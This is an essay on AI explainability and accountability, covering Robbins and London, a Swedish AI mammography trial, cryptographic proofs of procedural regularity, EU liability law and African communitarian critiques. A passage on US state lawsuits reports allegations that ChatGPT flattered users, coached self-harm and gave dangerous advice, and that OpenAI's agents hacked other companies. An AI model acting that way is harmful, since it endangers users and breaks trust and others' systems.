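Robbins's third argument concerns decisions that do need explanations. Suppose that researchers, at great expense, get a powerful loan model to explain its decisions. It rejects one applicant for being short and living in a neighbourhood where most people have dark complexions, and a human checker overrules the decision. It accepts another for having little debt relative to savings and a high income relative to rent, and the checker approves. In both cases the checker had to know beforehand which considerations were acceptable. But a lender that knows this could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning.

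Robbins concludes that nobody should use opaque machine learning for decisions that require an explanation. He is stricter than many who defend explicability. Cheon would let a large gain in accuracy outweigh the duty to explain, while Robbins would have a lender go back to explicit rules.

The argument overlooks that a checker can recognise a bad reason, such as refusing a loan because of the applicant's height, without having a complete list of good ones. In one of Robbins's own examples, a police officer tells a judge that an offender is high-risk because she is dark-skinned and looks menacing. The judge should reject the label, and does not need a full theory of dangerousness to do so.

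In a similar, well-known medical case, a neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they could tell that something was wrong. The network gave this rating because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Nobody needed a complete list of risk factors to see that having asthma was a poor reason to send someone home.

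Robbins could answer that people can only catch the bad reasons they recognise. Suppose the explanation for a model's diagnosis includes the exact colour of a patient's eyes. Robbins points out that a doctor could not immediately tell whether this was nonsense or a discovery. Researchers would have to test the link, and if it held up, doctors could use eye colour in diagnosis without the model. The explanation for a loan decision might similarly include a factor that looks harmless but stands in for race. Checking explanations can therefore reveal some bad decisions, which may be enough for an applicant contesting a refusal, but a decision that passes the check is not necessarily good.

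People who know which considerations are acceptable may also not know how much each should count. In the loan formula used earlier, debt counts twice. An applicant with an income of 60, a debt of 5 and no years at the address scores 60 − 10 + 0 = 50, which is just enough. If debt counted three times, the score would be 60 − 15 + 0 = 45, and the lender would refuse. Everyone may agree that income and debt are relevant without knowing which multiplier better predicts repayment. A lender can learn the multiplier from past loans and still have a formula short enough to read. Robbins's argument is mainly about deep learning and allows for such models, which learn from data but remain interpretable.

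Opaque models may also have a place in decisions that need explanations. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, agrees with Robbins that the decision is what needs explaining, and describes a health insurer that uses AI to screen claims. The insurer automatically pays claims that score high enough and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without the AI's help. Rejected claimants therefore get a decision from a person who can give reasons for it, and claimants who are paid don't need an explanation. The arrangement depends on employees judging each claim afresh, even though they know it failed the automatic check. The insurer tells them only that the claim is complicated and needs human attention.

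### Reliability in place of explanation

The philosopher Alex John London makes a broader case against requiring explanations in medicine. Experience showed that aspirin relieves pain and that lithium stabilises patients' moods. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have long prescribed lithium even though how it works remains uncertain.

Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. For many years surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because it seemed obvious that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, careful testing is a better guide than a plausible account of why something ought to work. Choosing a less accurate model because people can understand it may lead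 to missed diagnoses, and London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice".

London wants more than a high score before a system is trusted. Developers would have to state exactly which task the system is for, test it on varied data, compare it with current practice in trials that measure patients' health, and keep checking it afterwards. Regulators would restrict it to the tasks for which it had passed these tests. London thinks this would also serve accountability, since a hospital could justify its choice by pointing to the tests.

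Robbins would not accept a good record in place of an explanation. If the best heart surgeon in the world leaves a sponge inside a patient, a nurse who asks why learns nothing from hearing how good the surgeon is. But the two positions partly address different questions, since the surgeon's record is a good reason to choose that surgeon but doesn't justify leaving the sponge in the patient.

The pneumonia case is harder for London. London responds that the network may have correctly predicted who was likely to die under the hospital's usual care, and that the mistake was using it to decide who could safely go without that care. This is a fair diagnosis, but a test on more records from the same hospital would have confirmed the network's predictions, because the patients with asthma in those records had received intensive care too. Looking at the model's reasons was a much safer way to find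 the error than a trial that sent people with asthma home, which might have revealed it only after some of them died.

So London's argument counts against the claim that explanation is necessary, but leaves plenty of room for explanation to help. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* adds that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, which matters because an accurate system can't help patients if doctors don't use it.

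Buijsman makes a related objection on London's own terms. Final decisions affect patients and applicants, and a more accurate system does not always improve those decisions. In an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from AI. Those whose system was 85 percent accurate did worse than those whose system was 75 percent accurate, apparently because they put in less effort. Anyone justifying an opaque system by its results therefore has to measure how well people and the system perform together.

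### What a screening trial can justify

A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening did this. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard. In the other group, AI software sent a scan to two radiologists if it rated the scan high-risk and to one otherwise, and it helped them spot suspicious areas. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* identifies the software as Transpara, a convolutional neural network, which is a type common in image recognition.

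| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed later, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the detection rates in the first row and a 44 percent reduction in the radiologists' reading workload. The other figures are from Gommers and colleagues. The later cancers, called interval cancers, were diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They were the trial's main outcome, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20 percent higher with AI. The rate was 12 percent lower, with a margin of error from 35 percent lower to 18 percent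 higher. This met the trial's standard but did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

The first three rows are connected, because screening with AI found 6.4 of about 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women, or 80.5 percent. Most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening, while the number found later fell only slightly. This could partly reflect overdiagnosis, the detection of tumours that would never have caused trouble. The Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks a real benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive. These figures do not show whether fewer women died.

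Even so, the trial gives a screening service good reason to adopt the software, and nobody had to explain the network to obtain that reason. The trial also addresses Buijsman's worry that people and machines may work badly together, because it measured their combined results. Buijsman accepts that an opaque system that leads to better results in practice can't be opposed on the basis of results.

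Suppose the software rates a woman's scan as low-risk, a single radiologist clears it, and she learns a year later that she has cancer. The service can tell her that women as a group did at least as well under this arrangement as under the old one. That is a real justification, since nobody could have known before the screening which arrangement would be better for her. But she still would not know whether a second radiologist would have seen the tumour. Some women whose cancers went unnoticed with AI might have done better without it, and nobody can identify them from the trial.

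A patient whose tumour was missed mainly needs to know whether it was visible on the scan, and an explanation of her risk score might not tell her that. Screening suits London's argument well because radiologists can check a disputed result by looking at the scan again, without understanding the software, and later diagnoses reveal many of the mistakes. Neither check is possible in Lazar's example of the defendant kept in jail on a prediction of rearrest.

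The trial's evidence is also limited to one program in Swedish screening, with a radiologist reading every scan. It would not justify leaving the software to read scans alone. Results also do not always carry over from one place to another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes how Google's mammography system did well on past scans from five British screening services. When the researchers ran it at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, the new data differed enough that they had to readjust its threshold for flagging a scan.

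### The charge of a double standard

Critics of explicability also point out that human decision-makers, such as radiologists, are opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that people expect too much of automated decisions because they overestimate how transparent human ones are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, divides the argument into two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that, if so, it is a mistake to demand that AI be more transparent.

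Psychology offers some support for the first premise. Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly swapped the pictures, and asked them to explain their choice. Most did not notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people worry more about opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide (reported in Young 2022).

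The charge is a problem for anyone who treats explicability as a basic principle of medical ethics, as Adams (2023) does. Some critics say that the four traditional principles already cover it. Respect for autonomy requires doctors to inform patients, for instance, and justice requires a fair chance to appeal. Adams replies that explicability belongs among the principles because it enables the other four, since doctors who do not understand a tool cannot tell whether it is harming patients or treating them unfairly. The Swedish trial suggests that this is too strong, because it measured benefits and harms without any such understanding. But if Adams is right, every doctor who relies on intuition seems to violate the principle, and applying it only to AI looks arbitrary.

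Adams answers that human decisions have explanations even when the people who make them cannot supply those explanations. A doctor's hunches come from training, professional norms and shared habits, which others can study, whereas a model's learned patterns have no such reliable link to social norms. Studying doctors' shared habits can help uncover injustice. If doctors in general take women's chest pain less seriously than men's, researchers can identify the habit without any individual doctor admitting to it. The answer works less well for decisions that depart from normal practice, which are the kind people complain about. Guidelines can explain why doctors send certain patients home, but not why one doctor sent home a patient who met the guidelines' criteria for admission.

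The philosopher Uwe Peters gives a different reply, based on how giving a reason affects later decisions. A recruiter who says that an applicant lacked experience has made a commitment, because colleagues will object if the recruiter then hires someone with even less. Most people try to avoid such objections, so the recruiter starts to apply the stated reason in later decisions, even if it did not drive the first one. Follow-up studies of the swapped pictures fit this account, since people who had defended a face they did not choose tended to choose it when asked again.

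Post-hoc explanations of a model have no such effect. If an explanation attributes predictions of reoffending to age when the model really relies on ethnicity, the model will keep relying on ethnicity until someone intervenes. Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent for this reason. The effect also benefits future applicants more than the one whom the recruiter turned down for an invented reason. An organisation can make commitments even if its model cannot. A lender that cites debt as its reason for refusing a loan can test whether its model treats other applicants accordingly, and change the model if it does not.

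Hill accepts for the sake of argument that people are as opaque as AI, but disputes the second premise. Human minds are opaque in stable ways that are similar from person to person, and people know from long experience what to expect of them, whereas AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and may go wrong in unfamiliar ways. They might, for example, produce new forms of discrimination that are harder to detect. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms in some situations.

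Hill's reply seems the strongest of these, because it does not depend on people having special insight into themselves. It gives regulators a reason to examine AI more closely than they examine people. But Hill is worried about unpredictable behaviour, which regulators could address with wider testing or tighter limits on use as well as explanations.

### Being given proper consideration

Even a perfectly reliable procedure can leave people feeling that nobody listened to them. Buijsman cites the legal theorists Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie, who hold that defendants should have the chance to speak and present evidence even when a court could reach the right result without hearing them.

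In a related discussion of automated decisions, the philosophers Grant, Behrends and Basl argue that decision-makers owe the people they judge proper consideration, and that giving someone an explanation may not provide it. Suppose the refused loan applicant had lived at the last address for ten years and moved only because the building burned down. The lender's formula does not include this fact. The lender could accurately disclose the formula, the threshold and the arithmetic, and the applicant would then know exactly how the decision was made, but the lender would still not have considered the fire.

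A loan officer might instead hear about the fire, check the applicant's record at the old address, think hard about the case and still refuse, with only a clumsy account of why. This applicant has received a worse explanation but more consideration. If consideration matters most, a lender has to make sure that the relevant facts about a person can affect the decision, and making its model easier to understand is not enough. An opaque model can make it difficult to establish whether those facts can affect the decision, so this view still gives lenders a reason to be wary of opacity, but a short and fully published formula can also exclude relevant facts.

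## Holding people to account without explaining the model

An organisation that uses an opaque model still leaves evidence of its conduct, such as contracts, test results and the decisions themselves. Some lawyers and computer scientists argue that a forum can use this evidence to judge the people who built, bought and used a system, even if nobody knows why the model gave a particular output. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022) argue in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* that principles such as explainability achieve little unless somebody can hold organisations accountable for following them. This reverses the usual view that accountability depends on explainability.

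### Proving that a lender followed its rule

Suppose the refused loan applicant suspects that a manager turned the application down on a whim instead of using the lender's formula. Publishing the formula would not settle this, because the applicant still could not tell whether the lender had applied it. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2017) gives further reasons not to rely on disclosure. Tax cheats who knew which entries trigger an audit would avoid them, and lenders have trade secrets and customers' data to protect. The source code of a machine-learning system also shows only how the system learns, not the rule it learned.

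Kroll and colleagues propose that organisations instead design their systems to prove procedural regularity, meaning that the decision-maker applied the same procedure to everyone and did not design it to disadvantage any particular person. The decision-maker has to fix the procedure before knowing whom it will apply to, and the procedure and the inputs together must be enough to reproduce each decision.

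The method relies on two tools from cryptography. The first, a cryptographic commitment, turns a file into a short code, which the organisation publishes, and a secret opening key, which it keeps. Nobody can work out the file from the code, and the organisation cannot later produce a different file that matches the code. The second, a zero-knowledge proof, shows that a statement about secret information is true without revealing the information. For example, two millionaires could use one to find out which of them is richer without either revealing how much money they have.

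In the loan example, the lender would proceed as follows:

1. Before taking applications, the lender puts the formula and the threshold of 50 in a file. It publishes a commitment to this file, A, somewhere that fixes the date, such as a newspaper.
2. When the applicant applies, the lender makes a commitment, B, to the inputs: an income of 40, a debt of 5 and two years at the address.
3. The lender runs the formula, gets a score of 40, and makes a commitment, C, to the refusal.
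4. The lender publishes B and C with a zero-knowledge proof that the rule in A, applied to the inputs in B, gives the decision in C.
5. If the applicant sues, a court can order the lender to hand over the files and opening keys, and can check that they match the published codes.

Anyone can check the proof and see that the lender used the same A for every applicant. If a manager had refused someone whose score was 60, the lender could not have produced a valid proof. If the lender fails to open a commitment, the court can assume that its contents would count against the lender, much as US courts can when a party destroys evidence. The techniques work on any program, so the file could contain a neural network's weights instead of a formula, but Kroll and colleagues warn that the techniques can be inefficient.

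Kroll and colleagues also apply the method to the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which grants permanent residence to 50,000 people a year. Some applicants suspect that officials rig the draw. The software takes fresh random numbers from the computer each time it runs, so nobody can repeat a draw to check it. The remedy is to derive all the random numbers from one recorded starting value that no interested party controls. Chance is the only explanation the organisers could give a particular applicant for losing, so they have to account for whether the draw was honest.

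Procedural regularity does not guarantee that a rule is a good one, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the lender's secret formula also took 20 points off anyone born abroad. An applicant born abroad with an income of 60, no debt and no years at the address would score 60 − 20 = 40, and the lender would refuse the loan. Someone born in the country with the same record would score 60 and get the loan. Both proofs would be valid, because the lender would have applied the rule it committed to. The proof would also be valid if a clerk had mistyped the debt, because B shows which inputs the lender used, not whether they were correct.

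The lender could also prove facts about the rule itself, such as that reversing an applicant's gender would not change the result. A similar proof about birthplace would expose the 20-point penalty. But, like Lazar's check for race, it would miss stand-ins such as years at an address. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) replies to Kroll and colleagues that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because bias often comes from wider social processes and not from the code.

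### Records of what people did

A regulator who wants to know why the lender counts years at an address has to find out what people decided, and much of that never enters the code. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, propose that organisations keep records at every stage of the process, so that others can review all of it. They call this reviewability. Managers who commission a system, developers who build it and staff who use it would each account for their own part, which makes it easier to sort out who did what in a large organisation. The lender's records might look like this:

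| Stage | What the lender records | What a regulator could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Minutes, supplier contracts, assessments of risk | Why the lender wanted to score people and which risks it knew about |
| Model building | Sources of data, choice of inputs, test results | Whether anyone checked that years at an address predict repayment |
| Decision-making | The applicant's data, the score, what the loan officer did | Whether a clerk entered the wrong debt |
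| Investigation | Audits, complaints, changes made afterwards | Whether the lender ignored a known problem |

Cobbe and colleagues take their approach from English administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public bodies. The courts mostly ask whether officials made a decision properly, not whether they reached the right result. Officials must consider relevant information, ignore irrelevant information and avoid even the appearance of bias. They may take advice, but they may not hand the decision over entirely to someone else. They have no general duty to give reasons, although failing to give them is sometimes unlawful. This is good evidence against the claim that a forum always needs an explanation of a decision to judge it, though the law developed around decisions made by people.

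Cobbe and colleagues think courts could apply these standards to a public body's automated decisions, mostly without an explanation of how the model works. To check whether irrelevant information played a part, a court could examine the inputs that developers chose, the training data and the data about the person. This works well when someone gave the model information it should not have had, but less well when the model combines permitted inputs into a stand-in for a forbidden one, because a court cannot tell from a list of inputs which combinations matter. Cobbe and colleagues recognise this problem and would have reviewers also examine the inferences a model draws. In a neural network, those may be hard to find without some explanation of how it works.

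Another difficulty is that the organisation under review writes the records. Its manuals may describe a procedure that staff do not follow, so Cobbe and colleagues insist on records of what actually happened. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025) treats explainability as only one tool for accountability and lists others, including data loggers that resemble aircraft flight recorders. A lender could also publish commitments to its test reports, which would stop it from rewriting them after a complaint but not from writing them dishonestly in the first place.

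An organisation can overwhelm a regulator with too many records, deliberately or not, and detailed records of decisions about people put those people's privacy at risk. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want organisations to choose which records to keep based on who is likely to need them.

### Audits of outcomes

An auditor can also ignore both the model and the paperwork and look at how the lender treated people. This approach did not begin with AI. Kroll and colleagues cite a 1991 study of car dealers by the legal scholar Ian Ayres. He did not have to establish what any salesperson was thinking to find that dealers gave women and minorities worse prices than white men who used the same bargaining strategy.

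Suppose an auditor compares the lender's decisions on recent immigrants with its decisions on everyone else.

| | Recent immigrants | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 200 | 800 |
| Approvals | 60 | 480 |
| Approval rate | 30% | 60% |

Recent immigrants were half as likely as other applicants to get a loan. This might be because they earned less or owed more, so the auditor looks only at applicants with an income of 45 and no debt. The lender refused all 50 recent immigrants in this group and approved all 100 of the others. The formula explains this difference: the 50 had all been at their address for less than a year and scored 45, while the others had all been at theirs for at least a year and scored 50 or more. But the auditor can see without the formula that income and debt do not explain the gap, and the regulator can require the lender to justify it.

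The lender might reply that newcomers repay less often. As with Lazar's jailed defendant, past records cannot show whether this is true of the people the lender refused, but the lender could find out by lending to some of them.

Someone also has to decide which rates ought to be equal. Cobbe and colleagues describe a dispute over a US model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. The model had given a medium or high risk rating to many defendants who then stayed out of trouble, and its rate of such mistakes was over two times higher for black defendants than for white ones. The developers answered that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Both statements were true, and when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect model cannot be fair by both measures. Explaining the model would not resolve the dispute either, because the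 parties disagreed about what fairness requires.

Audits are weaker at finding causes. Kroll and colleagues mention an experiment in which changing a user's stated gender changed the advertisements the user saw, including those for highly paid jobs. The experimenters could not identify the mechanism. A regulator might reasonably act on such a result, but the company would then have to fix the problem, and an explanation of the system could make that much easier.

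### Liability when nobody knows what went wrong

Courts can make a company pay for harm even if nobody discovers why its product failed. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 with rules that also cover software, including AI systems. Manufacturers must pay for death, injury, and damage to property or personal data files caused by a defective product, whether or not they were at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The person claiming compensation must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them.

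Suppose an AI-controlled insulin pump gives a patient a dangerous overdose. If the patient presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test reports, and to present it in an understandable form. The court must keep disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the pump was defective. It also presumes a defect if the patient shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the overdose.

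Even with the evidence, the patient's experts may be unable to show what went wrong inside the model. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume the defect. It can presume the causal link in the same way. DataGuidance notes that under one of the directive's recitals (explanatory statements before the articles), the patient does not have to explain the AI system's specific characteristics to benefit from this rule. The patient has to argue that the difficulties exist but does not have to prove them.

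The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the pump worked correctly and the patient entered the wrong weight. This is easier if the manufacturer can explain the overdose. The rule therefore gives companies a reason to build systems they can explain, but the patient can be compensated even if they don't.

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge. A model's opacity is not enough to prove this, because testing can reveal that a pump gives overdoses even if nobody can explain them. The recitals in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) also state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

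The same recitals rule out liability for purely financial loss or discrimination alone, so the directive would not help the refused loan applicant. It does not cover any product yet, because it applies only to those that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December to write it into national law. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers who write from the defendants' side, reported in September that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so and twelve other states had drafts. The Finnish and Swedish drafts drop the word "excessive", which could make the presumption easier to obtain for complex products. Courts may have to decide whether the directive, which generally requires uniform rules, allows this.

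### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

In October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in separate state courts. They accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws by harming children and deceiving adults, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to kill themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing. OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. The courts have not yet tested the allegations.

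The states could prove most of this without explaining the model's outputs. To show that OpenAI misled people about its testing, they can compare its public statements with its internal records. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the states also allege OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and then abused the trust this created. The obvious evidence for this would be design documents and staff messages. An earlier investigation by 42 states sought similar evidence. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that investigators demanded records on how the company keeps users engaged and details of the chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

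Saved conversations can show what advice ChatGPT gave. Proving that the advice led to a death depends largely on evidence about the person who received it. The states also argue that the harms were foreseeable, so they need to show what OpenAI should have learned from earlier tests and complaints. The same kind of evidence would matter in Florida's separate suit from June, which includes claims of negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*.

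Explanations could still play a part. The states also blame OpenAI for AI agents that hacked into other companies. If OpenAI argued that nobody could have predicted this, an account of why the agents did it might help a court judge that claim. If a court ordered OpenAI to make ChatGPT safer, it might also want to know whether a proposed change dealt with the cause, although it could order tests of the changed version instead.

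### "Why me?"

A lender could satisfy its regulator in all these ways and still have nothing useful to tell the refused applicant. Lechterman's *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (2021) discusses a similar complaint about the World Bank, which political scientists have found to be highly accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly accountable to the people its decisions affect. Lechterman holds that people treated adversely by AI are themselves entitled to demand an account and seek redress.

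The tools described so far give the applicant only part of an answer. A cryptographic proof shows that the lender followed its rule, but not what the rule is. An audit compares groups, and this applicant may belong to a group that does well. The lender's records are more useful, because an applicant who can see them may spot a mistyped debt. But if the lender used a neural network, the records would contain the applicant's data and the refusal, but not how one led to the other.

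Cobbe and colleagues reply that they see no clear reason why individuals should have to understand and evaluate the models that judge them, particularly when they have little choice about being judged this way. Kroll and colleagues add that people who check only their own results cannot discover discrimination, which shows up only across many cases. These are good reasons to have regulators and auditors, but they do not resolve the applicant's complaint, because an applicant can want an answer from the lender without wanting to do a regulator's job.

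The lender could meet part of the complaint by having a loan officer decide the case from scratch and give reasons, as Buijsman's insurer does with claims that fail its automatic check. This helps less when the person has already been harmed. A defendant who has spent months in jail because of a risk score may want to know why that happened, and a new official's reasons for a different decision would not explain it.

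## The objection that the duty rests on Western values

Much of the case for explicability starts from an individual with private plans, such as the loan applicant who asks "Why me?" and wants to understand a decision and perhaps reverse it. Critics object that this picture of a person comes from Western philosophy, and that societies with a different picture have no reason to accept a duty based on it. *Whose responsibility?*, a 2026 review of responsible AI from an African perspective, reports that many scholars make a similar complaint about AI ethics as a whole. In their view, global frameworks present principles such as transparency and accountability as universal, although these often come from a liberal tradition centred on individual rights.

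### Values, forms and history

Critics often conflate three claims. The first is that people in many societies do not share the ideals behind explicability, above all individual autonomy. The second is that what counts as a good explanation varies, even among people who want one. The third is that rich countries and companies that promote the principle abroad repeat the colonial practice of imposing norms on others.

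Surveys and experiments can test the claim about form and show which values people hold. They can't show whether those values give a bank a duty to explain itself, or whether outsiders had any right to introduce that duty. Those are moral questions, and they can have different answers. A parliament might freely copy explicability from European guidelines even though its citizens care little for the values behind it. Nobody would have imposed the principle in that case. A foreign lender might also force the principle on people who already accept it but would have liked a say.

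### Persons through other persons

Communitarian ethics treats community and relationships as basic to what people are and what they owe one another. Imafidon (2022), in *African Ethno-ethics and Bioethical Principlism*, quotes John Mbiti's famous 1969 statement of the idea: "I am, because we are; and since we are, therefore I am." Ubuntu, a southern African name for a related family of ideas, usually appears in the saying that a person is a person through other persons. Afrika Techno Policy observes in *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) that writers on AI ethics often invoke ubuntu to correct Western individualism.

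The philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti defended a strong version in 1984. *Gyekye's Moderate Communitarianism* (Ansah and Mensah) quotes him as writing that it is "the community which defines the person as person", and not a fixed quality such as rationality, will or memory. On this view, being born human is only a start, and people become persons by taking part in the life of a community. *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?* (Segun, 2024) contrasts this with Kant's view that people realise themselves by making moral decisions independently.

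Kwame Gyekye thought that Menkiti and Mbiti left too little room for the individual. *Person and community in African thought* (Gyekye, 2002) sets out a moderate communitarianism that draws on the Akan people of Ghana. In Gyekye's account, Akan society is communal but also recognises individual rights and people's capacity to decide how to live.

Thaddeus Metz has turned these ideas into a general moral theory. In *A Relational Moral Theory* (2022), he argues that it fits people's moral intuitions at least as well as standard Western rivals such as utilitarianism. On this theory, people have dignity because they are capable of communal relationships, which combine identity (sharing a way of life and thinking as "we") with solidarity (caring how others fare and helping them). Segun prefers Metz's version to Menkiti's because Metz values relationships for their own sake and his theory can support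 individual rights.

### What the lone chooser leaves out

Suppose the refused applicant borrowed the 5 to pay a brother's hospital bill. The lender explains, accurately, that with no debt the score would have been 50 and the loan approved. Someone who treats borrowing as a purely personal choice can use this explanation to weigh the debt against the loan and plan better next time, but to someone who thinks a decent person helps his brother, it sounds like advice not to have helped.

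The explanation also leaves out the people who would have helped to repay. If the brother and a sister live with the applicant, the household's income might be 55. If the lender had used this figure instead of the applicant's 40, the score would have been 55 − 10 + 10 = 55, enough for approval. A counterfactual explanation or a feature attribution would not normally show this, because both describe the inputs the formula already uses. The family could learn this only from an explanation of why the lender scores individuals rather than households.

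A communitarian therefore has reason to want the lender to explain more of its choices to more people. It is much harder to argue on communitarian grounds that the lender owes no explanation at all, since the whole household has an interest in asking why it penalises relatives for supporting one another.

The same is true of autonomy. Relational autonomy, the view that people form and exercise self-direction through their relations with others, revises the value without abandoning it. *The Ubuntu Way* describes a related idea in African health research, where respect for autonomy has often meant respecting someone as a member of a community rather than as a separate rational individual.

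Khan and Ewuoso (2024), in *Epistemic (in)justice, social identity and the Black Box problem in patient care*, use relational autonomy and decolonial scholarship to criticise opaque AI in hospitals. They hold that black boxes create problems besides being hard to understand. Their title names one, epistemic injustice, which means wronging someone as a source of knowledge. A doctor might do this by trusting an unexplained score over a patient's account of her pain. If opacity can damage the doctor-patient relationship in this way, a relational view of autonomy adds to the case against opaque AI.

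Cornelius Ewuoso has also argued that trust and trustworthiness differ among social groups, according to ICTworks, a site about technology and development. So a hospital in Lagos should not assume that what reassures patients in Brussels will reassure its own. But a different account of trust may still include openness. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) object that the European Union's "Trustworthy AI" framework treats trust as a property that developers can design and measure. Drawing on African communitarian philosophy, they describe trust as a relationship that changes over time and includes transparency and mutual respect.

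### Should African researchers adopt explicability?

The philosopher Mary Carman and the computer scientist Benjamin Rosman, both at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, ask whether AI researchers in Africa should adopt the principle of explicability (Carman and Rosman 2020). They raise the question because values vary between cultures and outsiders have a long history of imposing theirs on Africa.

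Carman and Rosman's doubts are mostly about a different principle, respect for autonomy. It is one of the five principles in AI4People, a European framework they discuss, and Floridi and Cowls use the same five. *Should we trust machines?*, Carman and Rosman's shorter article for general readers, points out that critics in bioethics had already said this principle fails to do justice to communitarian values common across Africa. Those values focus less on the individual and may require exceptions to the principle so that an intervention can work. Carman and Rosman add that very few Africans have helped to write the international frameworks. This might not matter if the principles in them applied everywhere, but the frameworks hardly address the possibility that they don't.

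They still conclude that explicability can help researchers develop AI responsibly and with sensitivity to African interests and values. They also think it can help with some of the technical problems of machine learning, which would give researchers a reason beyond ethics to adopt it.

One of their examples of technology that ignores local conditions shows how this might work. Researchers have used mobile phone records to estimate how many people live in an area before and after a disaster, but vulnerable people are less likely to have phones. Suppose two towns each have 1,000 inhabitants, but 800 people have a phone in the first and only 200 in the second. An agency that sent aid in proportion to phone users would send four times as much to the first town, although the second is probably poorer. Anyone who knew the estimate came from phone records could ask who was missing, and local people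 would be especially likely to know.

This is a good argument for explicability that does not rely on autonomy. The agency needs to understand its estimate to help the right people, which is a matter of beneficence and justice. If explicability serves those principles too, it can be justified despite doubts about whether autonomy suits communitarian societies. But the argument shows only that explanation is helpful. The agency could also have found the mistake by counting people in a few villages and comparing the results, as London would recommend. And the explanation would mainly benefit the researchers, who could correct their estimate without telling anyone in either town how they had made it.

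### Norms from outside

The claim about history does not depend on any theory of personhood. Segun argues that AI from rich countries spreads those countries' values, and cites Michael Kwet's term "digital colonialism" and Abeba Birhane's "algorithmic colonization" for this process. On this account, technology companies present themselves as the answer to Africa's problems while extracting its data and paying its workers poorly to label images and text.

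In *African Data Ethics*, an analysis of 50 documents on the subject, Barrett, Okolo and colleagues (2025) point out that European colonisers took up the Enlightenment's emphasis on rationality, declared Africans incapable of reason, and then claimed a moral obligation to educate them. People who know this history may well be suspicious when Europeans tell them how much reasons matter.

Segun's complaint concerns AI in general, and one of Segun's cases could easily support a demand for explanation. In October 2020, Nigerians protesting against police abuses shared photographs and videos of the abuses on Facebook, and the company's software flagged these as disinformation and deleted them. Facebook had developed the software in response to disinformation after the 2016 US presidential election, and Segun thinks it lacked the context to deal with events in Nigeria. Here the company imposed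 the software on Nigerians, not a duty to explain it. The protesters would have been better off with a reason for each deletion and a way to complain, and withholding these out of respect for African values would have made no sense.

The origin of a principle also does not settle whether it is a good one. Colonial history is more relevant to who should decide. A foreign firm that sells a lender an opaque model without consulting the people it will be used to assess is imposing something on them, and this would still be true if the model came with an explanation they never asked for. In both cases the remedy is to involve them in the decision, and they can hardly take part without learning something about what the system does.

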